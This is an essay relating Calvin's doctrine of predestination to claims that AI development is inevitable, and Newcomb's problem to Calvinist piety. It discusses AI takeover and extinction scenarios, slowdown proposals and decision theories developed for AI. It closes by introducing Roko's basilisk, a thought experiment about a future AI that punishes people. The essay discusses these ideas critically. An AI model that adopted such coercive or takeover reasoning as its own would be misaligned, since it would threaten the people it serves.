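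Calvin held that election, God's choice of those who will be saved, is unconditional. He argued that God foresees what will happen only because he has decreed it, so a good life is a result of election and can't be the reason for it. This rules out the gentler theory that God chooses the people he foresees will live well.

Calvin thinks humans have no right to ask why God chose one person and not another, because whatever God wills is just by virtue of his willing it. If someone asks why God did something, the answer should be "Because he pleased". To ask why he pleased is to look for something greater than God's will, which doesn't exist. Calvin denies that this makes God a tyrant, since God owes sinners nothing. But he also believes that God decreed Adam's fall, which condemned whole nations "with their infant children" to eternal death, and he admits that this decree is "dreadful".

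Calvin's opponents said that if God makes sin necessary, sinners aren't to blame for it. Calvin answers that a man who falls because God ordained it still "falls by his own fault", because the wickedness is his own. They also said that if God has already settled everyone's fate, nobody has a reason to behave well. Calvin concedes that many people use predestination as an excuse, and compares them to pigs. But he replies that God elects people so that they will be holy, which makes their good conduct part of the decree. Preaching also has a purpose, he says, because God uses it to bring people to faith. He makes a similar point about ordinary prudence in Book 1 of the *Institutes*, where he says that the God who fixed the length of our lives also trusted us to look after them.

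### Four claims about the future

People who call a technology inevitable could mean several things, and the differences matter a great deal for what anyone should do.

| Claim | What settles the outcome | What if people chose differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Predestination | God's decree | God has decreed their choices as well |
| Causal determinism | Earlier events and the laws of nature | The outcome could differ, but they were always going to choose as they did |
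| Fatalism | Fate, or nothing in particular | The outcome would be the same |
| Competitive pressure | Incentives, which make one outcome very likely | The outcome could differ if enough of them did |

Suppose a patient has an infection that antibiotics would cure. A determinist thinks the past has already settled whether she will take them, but agrees that if she recovers, it will be because she took them. A fatalist thinks she will live or die regardless. Only fatalism makes the antibiotics pointless. *Human agency at stake* discusses a critic who points out that determinism also leaves room for accidents of history, since a small cause can have large effects even if something earlier caused it.

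A person who believes in competitive pressure is making a forecast, such as a 90 per cent chance that some company will build superintelligence within twenty years. The pressure can leave each company unable to stop the race alone, even if all of them could stop it together. If one of ten racing companies drops out, the other nine continue, but a treaty that binds all ten can stop the race.

Many people inside AI companies seem to think that AI development could be slowed, but not easily by one company acting alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ruxandra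 Teslo, who told The New York Times about "a feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among the people who create AI. According to Teslo, some of them want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. A consistent fatalist wouldn't ask for outside help, because he would believe that no external force could stop AI.

### The argument from invention and incentives

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. Fortune reports that all three had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, and that a campaigner for pausing AI called Besiroglu a traitor for leaving to start Mechanize.

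They write that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the bottom.

They first argue that each technology depends on earlier ones, and that once those exist, somebody soon takes the next step. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found street grids, irrigation, currency and tax officials, much as in Spain.

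This is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had stayed home that day, we would still have telephones. But it is much weaker evidence that nobody could have prevented the telephone, because nobody was trying to. To show that people can't refuse a technology, we need cases in which they tried.

Barnett and colleagues discuss such cases in the second part, on incentives. Catholic monarchies failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. They conclude that people can't permanently give up a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They argue that AI offers one because a machine could, in principle, do any task. Someone still has to use a tool that helps with cleaning, but a thousand robots can clean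 a thousand rooms without anyone there. They therefore expect countries that refuse to automate to fall behind those that do.

They do accept that governments may delay such a technology or regulate its use. They see competitive pressure as the cause of its development and are close to fatalistic about where it leads. They expect an economy without human labour, which they welcome. The essay doesn't forecast extinction, and someone could accept it while thinking the machines will be perfectly safe.

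### Technocalvinism and blame

Luke Drago, who also runs an AI start-up, attacked the essay in *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute. He uses the word for the belief that nobody can control how technology develops and that people who speed it up are therefore "blameless." The name refers to Calvin's doctrine of double predestination. He thinks the belief attracts people because it can justify almost anything they want to build.

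Barnett and colleagues defend their work by saying that full automation would bring abundance and longer lives, and they never mention blame. But Miessler does express the attitude Drago describes. In *There Is Only One Technology*, he describes humans as apes moving through a tree of possible technologies, and likes this picture because it "takes the guilt and blame out of the conversation".

Calvin would have sided with Drago on this question. He insisted that people are guilty of what God has made necessary, and he despised those who used the decree as an excuse. "Technocalvinism" therefore describes the people Calvin complained about better than it describes his own doctrine. Other parts of the doctrine also have no counterpart in the argument by Barnett and colleagues, which doesn't divide humanity into the saved and the damned and relies on physical constraints that have no intentions.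 The two views are alike in that both describe an outcome that is already fixed and includes everyone, whatever they deserve.

Drago also thinks that people who believe in inevitability don't act as if they do. Calvin preached constantly to convert people whose fate he believed God had already settled, and Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, end their essay by advertising for engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Calvin's answer was that God works through preaching. Barnett and colleagues could answer that full automation will come regardless, but engineers can make it come sooner.

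That answer is consistent, but it concedes a lot, because if more engineers bring full automation sooner, fewer engineers or stricter laws would bring it later. Researchers who want to make AI safe need time, so a few years could decide whether it goes well. Anyone who shortens that time shares responsibility for what follows. Being replaceable doesn't remove all blame, just as a getaway driver is still to blame even if the gang would have found somebody else.

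### Technologies that people restrained

Drago claims that people's choices can influence the order in which technologies arrive, and he offers several examples. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. Wealthy donors who expected no profit helped start OpenAI, and so made today's AI arrive sooner. These examples support his claim, but they are weaker evidence that people can deliberately hold a technology back, because most of them show people hurrying one along or not bothering with it.

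Barnett and colleagues discuss better examples, such as countries holding back from cloning humans and the United States nearly giving up on nuclear power. They reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do the same job for a similar price. Cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. They think nuclear weapons are the proper test, since these have no substitute and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it.

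The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports the claim that AI cannot be stopped. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. Treaties, inspections and security guarantees seem to have kept many others from acquiring them. Nuclear materials are hard to make and fairly easy to detect, which is one reason people who want to restrict AI concentrate on advanced chips.

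Drago complains that the theory is unfalsifiable. If people give up a technology, the theory's defenders can say that its advantage wasn't decisive, and if a technology arrives late, they can say that it still arrived. The complaint is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues do say that a quick and overwhelming advantage makes a technology unstoppable, but testing this would require measuring the advantage independently of adoption. It would also require a time limit, since a theory that allows centuries of delay is little help to someone deciding what to do about AI this decade.

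The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that humanity, though not very good at acting together, could get better at it, and that a better coordinated civilisation could choose its technologies. Most of the failed bans on the list were attempts by single governments to control something their rivals wanted, so they don't show how well a joint ban would work.

A joint ban would need the United States and China, and their leaders' first reactions to a proposed slowdown supported the Mechanize view. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown in September 2026, Donald Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline falls far short of a limit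 on development, but countries negotiating a limit would need something like it.

### Inevitability as a source of power

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that calling human-level AI inevitable helps to bring it about. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, he calls this the "manufacture of inevitability". He writes that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us." In his account, executives keep saying that human-level AI is coming whether we like it or not, so investors fund it, researchers join the companies building it, and governments put off regulation so as not to handicap their own firms. Other kinds of AI research go short of money, and the prediction eventually comes true because so many people acted on it.

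If he is right, this kind of inevitability is almost the reverse of predestination. In Calvin's theology, God's decree holds whether or not anyone believes in it, but a self-fulfilling prediction fails if enough people stop believing it. Showing people that the prediction is self-fulfilling is therefore a way to resist it.

But O'Sullivan mainly shows that companies profit from the belief, which they would do whether or not it was true. The rivalry between companies and between countries may be real even if executives exaggerate it. He also says that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. That point is now out of date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written in November 2026, Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027.

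O'Sullivan treats warnings of extinction as part of the same campaign, since they make superintelligence seem certain and its builders indispensable. This account fits an executive who says the technology is terrifying and that his company has to build it first, but not people who want nobody to build it.

### Calvin's God and the black box

Meghan O'Gieblyn, an essayist who writes about religion and technology, uses Calvin differently in *Good Shepherds*, an essay in The Believer. Her comparison is about having to accept a decision without knowing the reasons for it, not about whether anyone can stop AI.

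O'Gieblyn begins in Seoul in 2016, where AlphaGo, a Go program made by Google's DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo made a move so strange that everyone in the room took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be decisive. Even the program's creator couldn't explain it. O'Gieblyn observes that similar systems now detect fraud and predict cancer, and that their makers can't follow how they reach their conclusions. People accept the results on something like "blind faith". Calvin asked believers for the same submission to a God whose judgments they couldn't understand.

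Trusting an AI whose reasoning is hidden does resemble trusting Calvin's God, but the grounds for trust are different. Calvin's God can't be wrong, because his will defines what is right. Nobody thinks this about an AI cancer test. Doctors trust it if it has been right before, and they can check its later predictions against what happens to the patients, so their trust is more like trust in an expert whose reasoning they can't follow. The comparison with Calvin's God is more troubling where nobody can check the prediction. If a judge keeps a man in prison because a program predicts that he is likely to reoffend, the prisoner never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong, and he may not be given any reasons that he could dispute.

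Calvin and AI companies also differ in their attitudes to curiosity. Calvin called the desire to know God's secret reasons "a species of madness". AI companies pay researchers to find out how their models work inside. The researchers have had only partial success, but they regard what they don't yet understand as a problem to solve.

### Prophets and apocalyptic writers

Most people who warn of AI doom don't believe it is predestined. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with "if", and a call for a global ban would make sense only if people could choose not to build it. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and asks the industry to pause. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published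 a scenario in which humanity doesn't survive. Semafor's *View* explains that this was a forecast of what would happen if AI progress continued unchecked. In 2026 the group published a plan for the United States and China to avoid that outcome by pausing together.

In the 1950s the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber drew a religious version of this distinction, between prophecy and apocalyptic writing. In his account, a biblical prophet warns people of a disaster so that they will change course and prevent it. An apocalyptic writer thinks God settled the end long ago, so readers can only learn what is coming.

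The Bible uses the image of God as a potter for both attitudes. In Jeremiah, God reshapes the clay and promises to spare a nation he has threatened if it gives up its evil ways. In his letter to the Romans, Paul writes that the clay has no right to ask the potter why he made it as he did, and Calvin quotes this passage in defence of predestination. Jeremiah's version better fits a researcher who asks governments to act.

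A warning can be conditional without saying so. Jonah's threat to Nineveh stated no condition, yet God spared the city once its people repented. Calvin read the threat as containing an unspoken condition, and held that God had intended all along to bring the city to repentance. So even a believer in predestination can treat a prophecy as a real warning, as long as the warning is one of the means God uses to carry out his decree.

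Some people's estimates are so high that they imply warnings will almost certainly fail. A person's p(doom) can't be higher than their probability that somebody will build the dangerous system. If Roman Yampolskiy means his figure of 99.99 per cent as an overall forecast, it implies that he is at least 99.99 per cent sure that somebody will build it, which is practically a belief in inevitability. But he may mean that doom is that likely if people build a superintelligence, in which case he could still think that they can refuse to build it.

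The two meanings can lead to very different numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would kill everyone with a probability of 99 per cent, and that the chance of somebody building it is 90 per cent. The overall risk is

0.99 × 0.90 = 0.89,

or 89 per cent. If a treaty reduced the chance of anyone building it to 20 per cent, the overall risk would fall to about 20 per cent. Someone who started at 89 per cent would sound like a fatalist but would have an excellent reason to campaign for the treaty.

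The hardest case is a post that Yudkowsky published on April Fools' Day in 2022. He announced that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, and that his institute would now aim to help people "die with dignity". The mood is closer to 4 Ezra than to Jonah. But he measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling a very small chance earns one unit of dignity, whether the chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. A fatalist would have no use for this scale, because he believes that nothing anyone does can change the odds. Yudkowsky was close to despair about the result, but he still thought that effort could affect it, and three years later he published the book calling for a ban.

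Despair and fatalism may still have the same effect on an audience. Someone who hears that the chance of survival is 1 in 10,000 may reasonably decide to spend more time with their family instead of trying to improve those odds. A prophet in Buber's sense therefore has to say what people could do as well as how bad things are.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), whose company builds some of the most powerful models, rejects the picture of AI developers rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster. He thinks that the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models and whether they hold back when something looks wrong, and that the right choices can make it very small. Yet he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

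Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree about what people can still choose. Yudkowsky thinks people can decide whether to build superintelligence, but that care will hardly help if they build it with anything like current methods. Amodei thinks somebody will almost certainly build it, and that the important decisions are about how and how fast. His essay argues both that a pause is infeasible and that it is undesirable, though the second argument would be unnecessary if the first were right. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, which means that his own company, at least, has a choice.

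### A delay of six weeks

The same essay, published on 30 November 2026, announced an actual delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Anthropic put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

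Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period, during which a company couldn't use a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic will try 14 days, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90. Lifland estimated the effects. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates them, using the same group's model.

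| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |

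The figures for waiting periods assume that companies apply them to successive new models. Even so, the gains are modest, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't add that much time.

The table fits competitive pressure much better than fatalism. Fatalism implies that every row should be close to zero, whereas under competitive pressure what people do matters, though one company's brief restraint matters very little. Barnett and colleagues could cite the first row as an example of their stream, since Anthropic's barrier hardly slowed it. But the delay is small because the measure is small, and the same model predicts a delay of months for a stronger one.

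The episode is also weak evidence that competition allows restraint. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original date or the new one, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have penalized the company. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is hard to interpret.

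People who want a full stop were scathing. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei suggesting 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 after reading the details, and he thinks the driver has to stop the car.

Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter, so the group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal. If China seems determined to race regardless, the group would want development to resume, but as slowly as America could manage without losing the race. The group takes competition as seriously as Mechanize does, but it wants governments to try to reach an agreement before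 anyone concludes that they can't.

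## Calvinist election, Newcomb's problem and choosing when the outcome is settled

Many of Calvin's followers lived strictly, worked hard and gave up ordinary pleasures, although they believed that nothing they did could affect their election. It isn't obvious why they did. Calvin's reply that God elects people so that they will be holy doesn't explain why a believer who is unsure of being elect should resist a particular temptation.

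### Weber and the signs of election

The sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known answer in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, first published in 1904 and 1905. Weber thought the doctrine left ordinary believers desperate to know whether they were among the elect. To comfort them, pastors advised them to work hard at a calling, the occupation God had given them. Success in it couldn't earn salvation, but believers could take it as a sign that they were already saved. They also disapproved of luxury, so they saved and reinvested their earnings. Weber argued that this helped form the attitudes behind modern capitalism.

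Many historians doubt the part about capitalism. Merchants in Florence and Venice were running banks and using double-entry bookkeeping long before Calvin was born. The economist Davide Cantoni compared German cities from 1300 to 1900 and found no sign that Protestantism made them grow faster. Most of the Protestant cities were Lutheran, though, so his study is a weak test of a theory about Calvinists.

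The puzzle about piety depends only on Weber's smaller claim, that some believers treated their own conduct as evidence of election, which is better supported. *The Puritans would one-box* (2023), a blog post, cites historians who found that New England Puritans used prayer and worldly success to learn whether God had chosen them. A reader of another blog recalls that the historian Christopher Hill explained Oliver Cromwell's behaviour in much the same way, and compared it with that of Marxists who work for a revolution they consider inevitable.

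Looking for signs can be a stronger motive than earning a reward. An undated release from the Stanford University News Service describes a 1985 article in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and George Quattrone argued that a Catholic can confess a sin or make up for it with good deeds, whereas a Calvinist may take a single sin as proof that he is damned.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists know the Calvinist's difficulty from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes.

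Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice. If it expected you to take only the opaque box, it put the million inside. If it expected you to take both, it left the opaque box empty. Suppose that it gets 99 per cent of its forecasts right, whichever choice people make. The expected value of taking one box is

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

If you take both, you are sure of the $1,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the predictor was wrong and the million is there too:

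$1,000 + (0.01 × $1,000,000) = $11,000.

There is an argument for taking both boxes, even though the case for taking one looks overwhelming. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and your choice can't change that. You therefore get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whether the million is there ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or not ($1,000 instead of nothing).

The two arguments come from different ways of calculating expected value. In evidential decision theory, you treat your choice as evidence about what is in the box, so you use the probability of each outcome given that choice. That gives the figures above and favours taking one box. In causal decision theory, you consider what your choice would cause. Since it can't affect the contents, you use the same probability of finding the million for both options. If you think that probability is 50 per cent,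 one box is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever probability you use.

With these prizes, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time for evidential decision theorists to take one box. So the puzzle doesn't require a supernatural predictor, although an all-knowing God would qualify.

### The Calvinist's choice

The philosopher Chris Bertram noticed while reading a dissertation on decision theory that Weber's Calvinist faces the same choice as in Newcomb's problem. In *Max Weber's Newcomb problem*, Bertram (2012) credits the Lithuanian scholar Zenonas Norkus with publishing the idea first, and Bertram's readers found it in older books. Michael Resnik's 1987 textbook *Choices* uses the Calvinist as an example, and Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* mentions the theologian Jonathan Edwards's struggle with predestination.

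| | God has elected you | God has not elected you |
|---|---|---|
| Live piously | Heaven, after a life of self-denial | Hell, after a life of self-denial |
| Live for pleasure | Heaven, after a life of pleasure | Hell, after a life of pleasure |

Heaven corresponds to the million dollars in Newcomb's problem, and earthly pleasure to the $1,000. Whatever God has decided, a life of pleasure is more enjoyable than a pious one, so a causal decision theorist would choose pleasure. But if the elect tend to live piously, a life of pleasure is evidence of damnation, so an evidential decision theorist would avoid it.

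In the Philosophy Now article *Predestination and the Wagers of Sin*, Howell uses the parallel with Newcomb's problem to defend the Calvinists. Critics often say the Calvinists were pious only to keep up appearances or to avoid hating themselves. Howell thinks it more charitable to see them as people who would take one box, a choice many people consider perfectly rational.

Howell also gives the best argument for taking both boxes. An honest friend who had looked inside the opaque box would advise you to take both, whatever he saw, because you would end up with more money. Similarly, if Satan knew whether a man was elect, he would advise him to enjoy himself, and would be acting in the man's interest. Howell's Calvinist replies that everyone who acts on this advice seems to end up in hell.

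That reply works better for Newcomb's problem than for Calvinist election. A player may have watched hundreds of people take both boxes and leave with very little, but no Calvinist has seen who was saved. The Calvinist's evidence that piety goes with election is the doctrine itself and whatever supports it.

The link between piety and election needn't be strong, however. Suppose that God has elected 60 per cent of pious people and 50 per cent of the others, and that heaven is worth a thousand times as much as the pleasures a pious person gives up. Piety then has an expected gain of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, against a loss of 1 in pleasures. If heaven is infinitely valuable, the pious life no longer has the higher expected value, for the reason Alan Hájek gave against Pascal.

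Calvin also placed God's decree outside time, so it may be wrong to say that God has "already" filled the box. This makes little difference to a causal decision theorist, whose argument requires only that human conduct does not influence the decree, and Calvin insisted that it does not.

If Calvinists faced Newcomb's problem, their behaviour might show what people do when they believe deeply, and for a lifetime, that they face it. *The Puritans would one-box* draws this conclusion but gives good reasons for caution. The Puritans may not have enjoyed idleness more than work, in which case they gave nothing up by working. Most of them also followed their ministers and didn't work through the argument themselves.

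### Arms in cold water

There is experimental evidence that people will put up with discomfort to get a good sign. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested 38 undergraduates who believed they were taking part in medical research. Each student held a forearm in cold, circulating water for as long as they could bear it. This first attempt lasted 30 to 40 seconds, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023).

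The experimenters then told the students that there are two types of heart, one of which leads to a longer and healthier life. They told some of the students that people with the better heart can tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and told the others that such people tolerate it for less time. None of this was true. The students pedalled an exercise bike and put their arms back in the water.

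Most of them changed their times in the direction they thought indicated a healthy heart. Enduring cold water cannot give anyone a different heart, and *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes what they did as "cheating on their own diagnosis". When the experimenters asked whether they had changed their times on purpose, 29 students denied it and nine admitted it. About 60 per cent of the deniers concluded that they had the healthier heart, compared with about 20 per cent of those who admitted it, or only about two people.

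Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the deniers knew at some level what they were doing and were hiding it from themselves. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, accepts that they were deceiving themselves but doesn't think this requires two contradictory beliefs. On his account, a student who wants a healthy heart and believes that a longer time indicates one may try harder without noticing. The experiment doesn't settle which account is right, but its main finding has some later support. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, found that women changed how much pain they tolerated when they thought this would indicate good skin in future, and misreported how hard they had tried.

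The original paper also included an experiment on voting with 315 students. Each student read one of two theories about which voters decide the margin of victory. Under one theory, a student could imagine that like-minded people would vote if he did. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec explain such behaviour with a simple sum:

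total value = value of the outcome + (weight × value of the news).

The "news" is whatever an action reveals about the person who takes it, and the weight is how much the person cares about that news. Suppose keeping her arm in the water for ten more seconds causes a student 3 units of discomfort but raises her confidence that she has a good heart from 50 to 70 per cent. If certainty would be worth 20 units of relief, the news is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 units. With a weight of 1, she gains 4 − 3 = 1 unit by keeping her arm in. But if she realises why she is doing it, the extra seconds are weaker evidence about her heart, and the news loses value.

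This suggests another explanation of Calvinist piety. Living piously can make a person feel reassured now, even though it can't cause election, and even a causal decision theorist can care about that reassurance. Howell objects that people who only wanted reassurance could have deceived themselves and remained impious. But the students deceived themselves by actually bearing the cold for longer, not just by telling themselves they had borne it well, so a desire for reassurance might produce real piety too.

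Tversky thought that Calvinists and students both mistake a sign for a cause. At a Stanford meeting on self-deception where Tversky discussed the experiment, the philosopher Kent Bach gave an everyday example. Researchers had found that baldness and heart disease often occur together, and Bach suspected that some men would now treat their baldness in the hope of protecting their hearts. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who organised the meeting, disagreed with Tversky. He thinks that acting to produce a good future and acting to show that one is already saved are two forms of rationality, and that neither reduces to the other.

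### Is election more like a predictor or a disease?

A rationalist blogger who retold the experiment in 2009 also took the Calvinists' side. He imagined two Calvinists who care only about their own happiness. One reasons that his fate is fixed and spends his life on debauchery. The other sees this, concludes that the first man is damned, and becomes a great minister to avoid the same fate. Tversky's analysis favours the debauched man. The blogger wrote that he would live a life of sin if and only if he would take both of Newcomb's boxes, and when readers challenged him, he chose virtue.

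Some of those readers thought the Calvinist was more like the smoker in another puzzle. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion that some people are born with causes both lung cancer and a craving for cigarettes. Smokers then get cancer more often, but quitting wouldn't protect anyone. Most people think somebody who enjoys smoking should carry on, whereas a simple version of evidential decision theory implies they should stop, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Election resembles the lesion because it causes both the holy life and the place in heaven.

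The blogger answered that the lesion affects only the craving. A smoker can notice the craving before deciding whether to smoke, and once he has, he learns nothing more about his lungs from the decision. God's grace is supposed to affect much more, including the believer's whole character and reasoning. The blogger asked his readers to imagine that a trillion Calvinists had heard this debate, and that all who then chose virtue went to heaven and all who chose sin went to hell. He thought it would be odd for a reader to expect to be the first exception.

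The philosopher Arif Ahmed has a case that makes the same point without God or a predictor. In it, the past determines everything you do. You have to take either a red bet or a blue bet, and both win if the past has determined that you take the blue one.

| | The past determined that you take blue | The past determined that you take red |
|---|---|---|
| Take red | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Take blue | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

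Causal decision theorists seem committed to taking red, because you can't change the past and red pays $9 more than blue in each column. But people who take red always lose a dollar, while those who take blue always win one, and the $10 prize is impossible to win. If God's decree covers conduct as well as salvation, and all the elect live piously, then heaven after a life of pleasure is equally impossible, so the Calvinist has no reason to be tempted by it.

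In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts that Ahmed's cases favour evidential decision theory but thinks Newcomb's problem favours causal decision theory, and proposes a new theory to handle both.

### Functional decision theory

Howell makes a theological mistake in drawing the parallel. He writes that God chooses the elect by predicting whether they will sin, which would make God very like Newcomb's predictor, but Calvin rejected that gentler doctrine. Bertram's version avoids the mistake because it requires only a correlation between piety and election.

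The difference need not matter to evidential decision theorists, who accept any correlation as a reason to act, or to causal decision theorists, who never accept correlation alone. But it matters a great deal in functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed in *Functional Decision Theory* as part of research on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Newcomb's problem is less far-fetched for an AI than for a person, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it to find out what it will do.

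In functional decision theory, you treat your decision as the output of a procedure and ask what would follow if the procedure gave one output or another everywhere it runs. Two calculators of the same model show the same answer to 67 × 23, even though neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor has in effect worked through your decision procedure in advance. *Notes on can you control the past* explains that the predictor doesn't need to simulate your whole mind, as long as it reasons accurately about what the procedure will decide. If your procedure leads you to take one box, the predictor will have foreseen that and put in the million, so you should take one box. The smoker should carry on smoking, because the lesion involves no prediction of his decision.

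The blogger kallisti applied functional decision theory to Calvin's doctrine of election. In Calvin's account, God elects people without regard to what they would do, so his decree doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure. Kallisti therefore concluded that functional decision theorists, unlike evidential ones, should live a life of "debauchery".

| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
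| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion (simple version) | Give up | Smoke | Smoke |
| God elects those he foresees living well | Piety | Pleasure | Piety |
| God elects unconditionally | Piety | Pleasure | Pleasure |

The last entry is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how Calvin's God makes sure that the elect become holy. If he does this by changing what they want, he acts like the lesion, and kallisti is right. He might instead give each of them a mind whose own reasoning will lead to piety. He would then have to know where the reasoning of each possible mind leads, much as the predictor does, and someone whose reasoning led to debauchery would have a kind of mind that God never gives to the elect.

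To decide between these readings, we would have to say what else would be different if a procedure had a different output. Nobody has a full theory of that. The paper *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues for functional decision theory but concedes that a complete version of that decision theory will need one.

Many philosophers reject functional decision theory. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so you can see the million before you choose. Yudkowsky and Soares would still leave the $1,000 behind, because people who do so usually end up rich. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, considers it plainly rational to take both, even though the predictor rewards people who don't. The blog essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* adds that a theory of rational choice is about which acts are wise, which is a separate question from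 how to program an AI. A Calvinist who took both boxes could use this distinction to agree that it is better to be the sort of person who resists temptation, while still thinking that resisting gains him nothing.

### One puzzle in theology and decision theory

A commenter on Bertram's post used the parallel to mock people on the rationalist forum LessWrong, saying that they hold "an almost religious conviction" that taking one box is correct, and that the link to Calvinism made these "very strange people" easier to understand. Yudkowsky founded the forum, and many people who worry about AI read it.

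The resemblance to Calvinism doesn't count against taking one box, because both answers to Newcomb's problem have a theological counterpart. Evidential decision theorists, who take one box, follow the same steps of reasoning as Weber's Calvinists, a much closer match than the one between extinction and the apocalypse. People who take both boxes reason like the opponents who told Calvin that, if God has settled everyone's fate, nobody has a reason to behave well.

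If taking one box is rational, then piety may have been a rational response to believing in election, but that is no evidence that God elects anyone. An atheist can take one box, and a Calvinist who would take both can still go to church because he loves God.

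## Damnation and Roko's basilisk

The reasoning behind Newcomb's problem also led to the idea in the AI debate that most resembles hell. On 23 July 2010 a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on LessWrong in which a future AI punishes people who knew that it might exist and didn't do enough to bring it about. Other users named it after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just reading about the idea was supposed to put you in danger. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post, observed that it had become mostly a meme for mocking LessWrong.

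### Roko's argument

Roko's AI has good aims, which popular versions often leave out. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. He called this goal coherent extrapolated volition. Roko tried to show that it could lead to torture. Two wiki articles reconstruct his reasoning, Alignment Forum's *Roko’s basilisk*, which comes from the LessWrong community, and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, which comes from a site critical of it. The argument has five premises:

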